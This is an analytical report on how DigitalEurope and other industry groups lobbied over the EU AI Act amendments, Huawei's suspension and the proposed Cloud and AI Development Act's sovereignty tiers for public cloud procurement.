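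DigitalEurope welcomed the change for machinery but said that lawmakers had "dropped the ball for our medtech innovators and connectivity champions". MedTech Europe (2026) had also wanted the AI requirements placed in medical-device law. The outcome helped Siemens's industrial machine business, but its subsidiary Siemens Healthineers, like Philips and Roche, must still follow two laws. An earlier offer covering only machinery could have divided Siemens from Philips inside DigitalEurope, but the association's published papers always asked for changes for both machinery and medical devices.

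The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That is fairly accurate for the scanner, since Philips gets an extra year and a promise of later relief, but less so for machinery, where a different law will now govern the AI.

### Whose interests did the requests serve?

In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Digital Omnibus mainly served large American technology companies. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with lobby papers and found matches with DigitalEurope's papers on delaying the AI Act, ending registration and using personal data to train AI.

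In its reply of 23 February, DIGITALEUROPE pointed to its broad membership and its members' equal votes. It said its work on the omnibus mainly concerned industries such as machinery, health technology, energy and cybersecurity, and it accused the groups of quoting it selectively.

The reply is right about Section B. The request to move products there mainly benefits manufacturers, and it came first in DigitalEurope's paper of June 2025, seven months before the two groups published their analysis. A week before the reply, DigitalEurope's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) also put the problems of machinery, medical technology and industrial software first. The two groups examined three changes to the AI Act, on registration, delay and sensitive data, but none to Annex I. They left out the request that mattered most to many of DigitalEurope's manufacturers, which is understandable because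 the Commission's November proposal didn't move any products to Section B.

The delay in the final law matches what lobbyists wanted, but this shows little about their influence. DigitalEurope wanted to wait "at least 12 months" after publication of the standards, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote CCIA asking for the same period after standards, codes or guidance became available. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The reasons stated in the final law are late standards and missing national authorities, which lawmakers could see without lobbyists' help. Lobbying may still have affected the length of the delay.

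The delay also helped both kinds of member. Philips gets another year to bring its scanner into compliance, and Microsoft or Google gets another 16 months for any of its products that rank job applicants. But the delay didn't cover the duties of general-purpose model makers, which had applied since August 2025. Pausing the whole Act, as Meta wanted, would have helped model makers much more than the delay DigitalEurope requested.

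DigitalEurope's reply fits registration less well. Registration is mainly required for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A scanner or machine that is high-risk only because of Annex I normally does not have to be registered, except during tests in real-world conditions. The companies with most to gain from ending registration were therefore sellers of business software, banks that build their own scoring tools, and technology companies with products in those areas. Energy and telecoms companies had a further reason to want it ended, since AI that runs critical infrastructure is registered in national databases, which DigitalEurope said would attract attackers.

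The Commission's proposal on registration was much closer to DOT Europe's request than to DigitalEurope's, although Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call it "completely in line" with both. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the databases altogether, while the Commission and DOT Europe wanted to end registration only where a provider of an Annex III system had concluded that it wasn't high-risk. Registration matters most in those cases, because the provider makes the judgement itself and outsiders might not otherwise know about it. Lawmakers rejected even the Commission's narrower version. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the registry's return, CCIA found the deal lacking in genuine simplification, and DigitalEurope praised its treatment of machinery.

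The groups' case is strongest on personal data. DigitalEurope wanted companies to be able to rely more on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require people's consent, when they use personal data to develop AI models. The Commission proposed to confirm this in the separate data part of the Digital Omnibus. Google and Meta would probably gain the most, because they hold far more data about consumers than a machine builder does. Philips would gain less from this ground alone, because patients' scans are health data, which EU law protects more strictly. DigitalEurope says it only wants to clarify existing law, but a clarification can still greatly help a company that was unsure whether it could use its data.

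A related request on sensitive data did serve manufacturers. Philips may need data on patients' ethnicity to check whether the scanner works equally well for different ethnic groups. The AI Act lets it use this data under strict conditions, including that it delete the data once it has corrected any bias. DIGITALEUROPE objected in its February paper that product laws may require companies to keep such records for audits. Google instead wanted the permission to cover all AI systems and general-purpose models, not just high-risk systems. The final law extended the permission, as Google had asked, but kept the deletion rule.

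## Where members are based: Huawei's suspension and preference for European suppliers

A member's home country can matter as much as its business. Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei all make telecoms equipment, so the AI Act affects them in much the same way, but they have opposing interests in rules on who may supply that equipment. At a briefing in May 2026, the European Commission (2026) said it was encouraging member states to exclude the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from their networks. Ericsson or Nokia could win the contracts that Huawei loses.

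### Huawei's suspension

DigitalEurope suspended Huawei in March 2025, during a Belgian investigation into suspected bribery at the European Parliament. Prosecutors had charged four people with active corruption and criminal organisation and a fifth with money laundering, according to *Brussels tech lobby distances from Huawei following probe into alleged Parliament corruption* (Armangau, 2025). Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope's Director General, told staff that the suspension was a precaution and "does not imply any assumption of guilt". Huawei has denied wrongdoing.

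DigitalEurope also said that Huawei's access to its work was "already limited", but the statement did not say since when or why. The most likely reason is concern about the security of Chinese equipment, which long predates the bribery case, but that is a guess. If it is right, Huawei had lost influence because of its nationality before anyone accused it of bribery, and a company can have an equal vote and still be shut out of some discussions.

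A month later, on 24 April, Commission spokesman Olof Gill said that Huawei's representatives could no longer meet officials or enter Commission buildings, according to Agence Europe's *Huawei representatives denied access to European Commission* (2025). The Commission also stopped meeting associations that represent Huawei's interests. The EU Transparency Register listed Huawei as a member of 22 associations, and Report.az's *European Commission blacklists lobby groups tied to Huawei* names DigitalEurope among those that had already moved to suspend it.

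The ban therefore didn't cause DigitalEurope's decision, but it gave the association a strong reason not to reverse it, since much of its work is meeting the Commission. The board of SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, went further and decided on 28 April to expel Huawei, citing the Commission's ban (ESS News, *SolarPower Europe expels Huawei amid EU bribery probe*, 2025).

DigitalEurope removed Huawei from its website in March 2025. It does not appear to have announced since then whether Huawei has returned or left.

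The suspension came three months before DigitalEurope published its main requests for changing the AI Act, so Huawei probably had little or no part in them. But the suspension was over suspected bribery, not Huawei's views on AI, so it is weak evidence of how much Samsung, Sony or NTT Data can influence a paper. The share of chairs is better evidence. Only 7% of policy-group chairs were Asian in spring 2026, compared with about a fifth of the companies in the membership survey. This suggests that Asian members have little influence, unless they didn't want the posts.

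Samsung's interests in AI law are probably closer to Apple's than to Huawei's, because Samsung and Apple both sell phones with AI features. Japanese companies have taken a public position on the EU's planned cloud law through CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026). In it, associations representing companies from Japan, the United States, Britain and elsewhere reminded ministers of Europe's record of openness. The statement concerned access to the European market, not the AI Act.

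### What a preference for European suppliers would do

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and it was still a proposal in mid-November. Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, and developers of large AI models often use them to train their models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the Commission wants to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers.

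Faster permits for data centres would help both American and European companies. The dispute is mainly about public purchasing. Ministries, courts and other public bodies would have to assess how sensitive each use is and buy a cloud service that meets one of four levels.

| Level | Main conditions for the provider | Estimated share of public-sector computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is established in the EU, keeps the data there and certifies its own compliance. It may have foreign owners. | 70% |
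| 2 | It and its subcontractors are based in the EU, and it guarantees protection against foreign access to customers' data. | 20% |
| 3 | It is under EU ownership and control, or comes from a country that the Commission has approved. | 9% |
| 4 | It is free of foreign control, with no exception for allies, and has effective control over all its software. | 1% |

The conditions come from summaries by the law firms Freshfields, Jones Day (*European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, 2026) and Hogan Lovells (*The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*). The shares are Commission estimates, taken from an article reposted on longform.social.

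Amazon, Microsoft and Google should be able to meet Level 1, which covers most of the work. Their main difficulty at higher levels is the US Cloud Act, which can force an American company to hand over data it stores for customers. According to Jones Day, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said this made the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission could approve a foreign country for Level 3 only if it met three conditions. EU law must already recognise the country's data protection as adequate, its government must be unable to use the provider to obtain data unlawfully or cut off the service, and that government must give EU cloud companies equivalent access to its public contracts. The EU already recognises data protection in Japan and South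 Korea as adequate, but not in China, so the rule would treat Asian members differently from each other as well as from European ones.

American companies would lose access to about a tenth of public-sector work if they failed to qualify for Levels 3 and 4, and to nearly a third if they also failed to qualify for Level 2.

Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, would face fewer competitors for those contracts. Less competition could help European cloud companies, whose share of the European market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA*. With a reliable public customer, they could justify building more data centres.

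But smaller European companies might not benefit. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned in July that most independent providers couldn't meet the conditions and that dependence on American technology would increase (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). A large group like Schwarz can more easily pay for certification. Level 4 would also be hard to meet for any European provider whose service depends on American software. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the law to preserve the status quo more than change it.

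Manufacturers buy from both European and non-European suppliers. The levels bind public bodies, so Siemens could still run its factories on any cloud, but selling to the public sector would be harder. If Philips offered its tumour-detection software to a public hospital as an online service running on Microsoft's cloud, and the hospital needed Level 3, Philips might have to move the software to another provider. Freshfields notes that the Commission could also extend the requirements to private companies in critical sectors. The requirements could then apply to some of DigitalEurope's energy and health members when they buy cloud services.

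In return, manufacturers would gain some protection if an American supplier suddenly stopped serving them. This concern is realistic, since a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission presented the proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

The size of the costs is uncertain. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) reports that CCIA promoted a study that put them at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate. CCIA represents companies that would lose sales under the law, so the estimate needs independent checking.

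### DigitalEurope's position

DigitalEurope wants strict rules for a few very sensitive uses and open competition for the rest. It calls this "high fences for small fields and low or no fences for everything else" in a headline on its website.

On the day of the proposal, Bonefeld-Dahl called the cloud framework "a good starting point" in DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech Sovereignty Package can strengthen Europe but must encourage investment more* (2026), and welcomed its openness to companies from allied countries. The association supported safeguards for critical public work such as defence and justice, but rejected "China-style ownership control rules". It preferred what it described as the American approach, which lets trusted foreign-owned companies handle sensitive government work if they meet strict control and security requirements.

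This left open the hardest question, what to do about Level 4, which does restrict ownership and has no exception for allies. In an undated questionnaire, *Quick take on CADA*, DigitalEurope asked respondents whether to accept the ownership rule, replace it with a test of who controls the service, or delete Level 4. A control test might admit a European subsidiary of Microsoft if its American parent could neither read the data nor switch off the service.

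The answer options favoured openness. Anyone who wanted a broader ownership rule had to write it in under "Other", and removing the rule was the first item on the list of possible lobbying priorities. The form shows that DigitalEurope didn't treat the matter as settled when it wrote the questions, but not how anyone answered them.

The association called for EU countries to buy AI, cloud services, chips and other technology together instead of imposing restrictions. It claimed that joint purchasing for needs such as protecting critical infrastructure would have "ten times more effect than restriction", but gave no calculation. The request suits a mixed membership, because Schwarz Digits could compete for larger contracts and Microsoft could still bid for them.

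On 1 July, when DIGITALEUROPE announced its new board, Bonefeld-Dahl said that members wanted sovereignty "done not through overregulation and protectionism". The new board, with only one American company, had barely taken office, so her wording is weak evidence of its views. But European members have their own reasons to oppose protectionism. Members, including many European companies, report their fastest growth in the United States, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital industries call for European preparedness, unity and urgent investment* (2026). A company like Siemens could lose American sales if Washington retaliated.

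### What companies and other associations wanted

Bitkom had taken a similar position in its *Position Paper Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), which asked for a precise definition of "sovereign cloud" and said that the aim was to help European providers compete, not to restrict access to the market.

CCIA was much more hostile than DigitalEurope. CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), published the same day as DigitalEurope's welcome, objected that the Commission was excluding trusted companies because of where they were headquartered. Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also predicted higher prices for governments. If these associations reflect what Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted, DigitalEurope didn't simply repeat its American members' view.

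European cloud companies wanted more than DigitalEurope asked for. In March 2026, chief executives of European digital companies signed CISPE's *Joint Call for a Sovereign and Resilient European Cloud Policy* (2026), which asked for public purchasing to put "sovereign European solutions" first. They warned against "sovereignty washing", meaning selling a service as sovereign when a foreign company still controls it. When the proposal appeared, CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) praised the definition of Level 3 but criticised loopholes for subcontractors.

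The telecoms operators' association Connect Europe (2025) asked for targets for public bodies' use of European cloud services. It counted Swiss and British services as European, which would suit DigitalEurope's members in those countries better than a definition limited to the EU.

Airbus, a DigitalEurope member in 2023, had gone further than the association in March 2025. With Dassault Systèmes and more than 90 smaller companies and lobby groups, it asked the Commission for a public fund for European technology, according to Reuters' *Airbus and others call for sovereign infrastructure fund, buy European* (2025). The signatories also wanted Europe to buy more from its own suppliers, but said their aim was "not to exclude non-European players", according to Reuters' *Airbus leads call for Europe to create sovereign infrastructure fund, buy European* (2025). The disagreement was therefore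 mostly about how much to help European suppliers, and less about whether to exclude American companies.

### The European Tech Creators

By June 2026, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had formed a standing group, the European Tech Creators, with regular access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. All except ASML and Mistral were on DigitalEurope's October 2023 member list.

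In *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, the seven chief executives in European Tech Creators asked for digital rules to be "agile guardrails" instead of detailed requirements. They also wanted companies to remain free to decide by contract how they share data, protect intellectual property and use AI in industry. For example, Siemens and a factory owner could agree on who may train AI on data from a machine. Their other requests included easier mergers, more support for European technology and a permanent forum with political leaders.

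They asked only for more use of "trusted technology", not for public contracts to be reserved for European suppliers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the cloud proposal a step in the right direction but too slow, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

The seven may have formed the group because they found DigitalEurope's membership too mixed for it to speak for them. They could then call for European champions without first persuading Google or Microsoft. DigitalEurope's American members also have different interests in merger policy and support for European technology.

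But the companies seem more likely to have added a second lobbying channel than to have broken with DigitalEurope. SAP, Siemens, Nokia and Ericsson kept their seats on its board. The heads of SAP and Nokia also signed DigitalEurope's *CEO AI and critical tech declaration* (2026), alongside those of Bosch, Schneider Electric and Philips. On AI, the group's requests for simpler rules and freedom of contract were close to what DigitalEurope already wanted. ASML and Mistral, which were not on the 2023 list, also gave the others a reason to meet elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can use DigitalEurope for AI rules and a smaller European group for industrial policy.

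The Next Web points out that EU negotiators moved towards a deal on the Digital Omnibus within a week of the group's meeting with von der Leyen in late April. This timing is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had proposed the delay five months earlier and Germany was pushing for lighter rules anyway.

### Two descriptions of the membership

DigitalEurope described itself as representing "leading US and EU technology companies" in a lobbying report to the U.S. Senate signed on 21 January 2026. Two days later, in a press release from Brussels, it called itself the leading association for "digitally transforming industries in Europe" and said it stood "with Europe" on sovereignty, while calling cooperation with the United States essential.

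Both descriptions are defensible, and each puts first the members its audience is likely to care about. The American report also lists lobbying on the US government's AI Action Plan and on the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad. It doesn't include what DigitalEurope asked for. More exports could help Nvidia and Microsoft but increase competition for Schwarz Digits at home. European companies that supply American firms could also gain. The phrase "US and EU" leaves out Samsung, Sony and the other Asian members.
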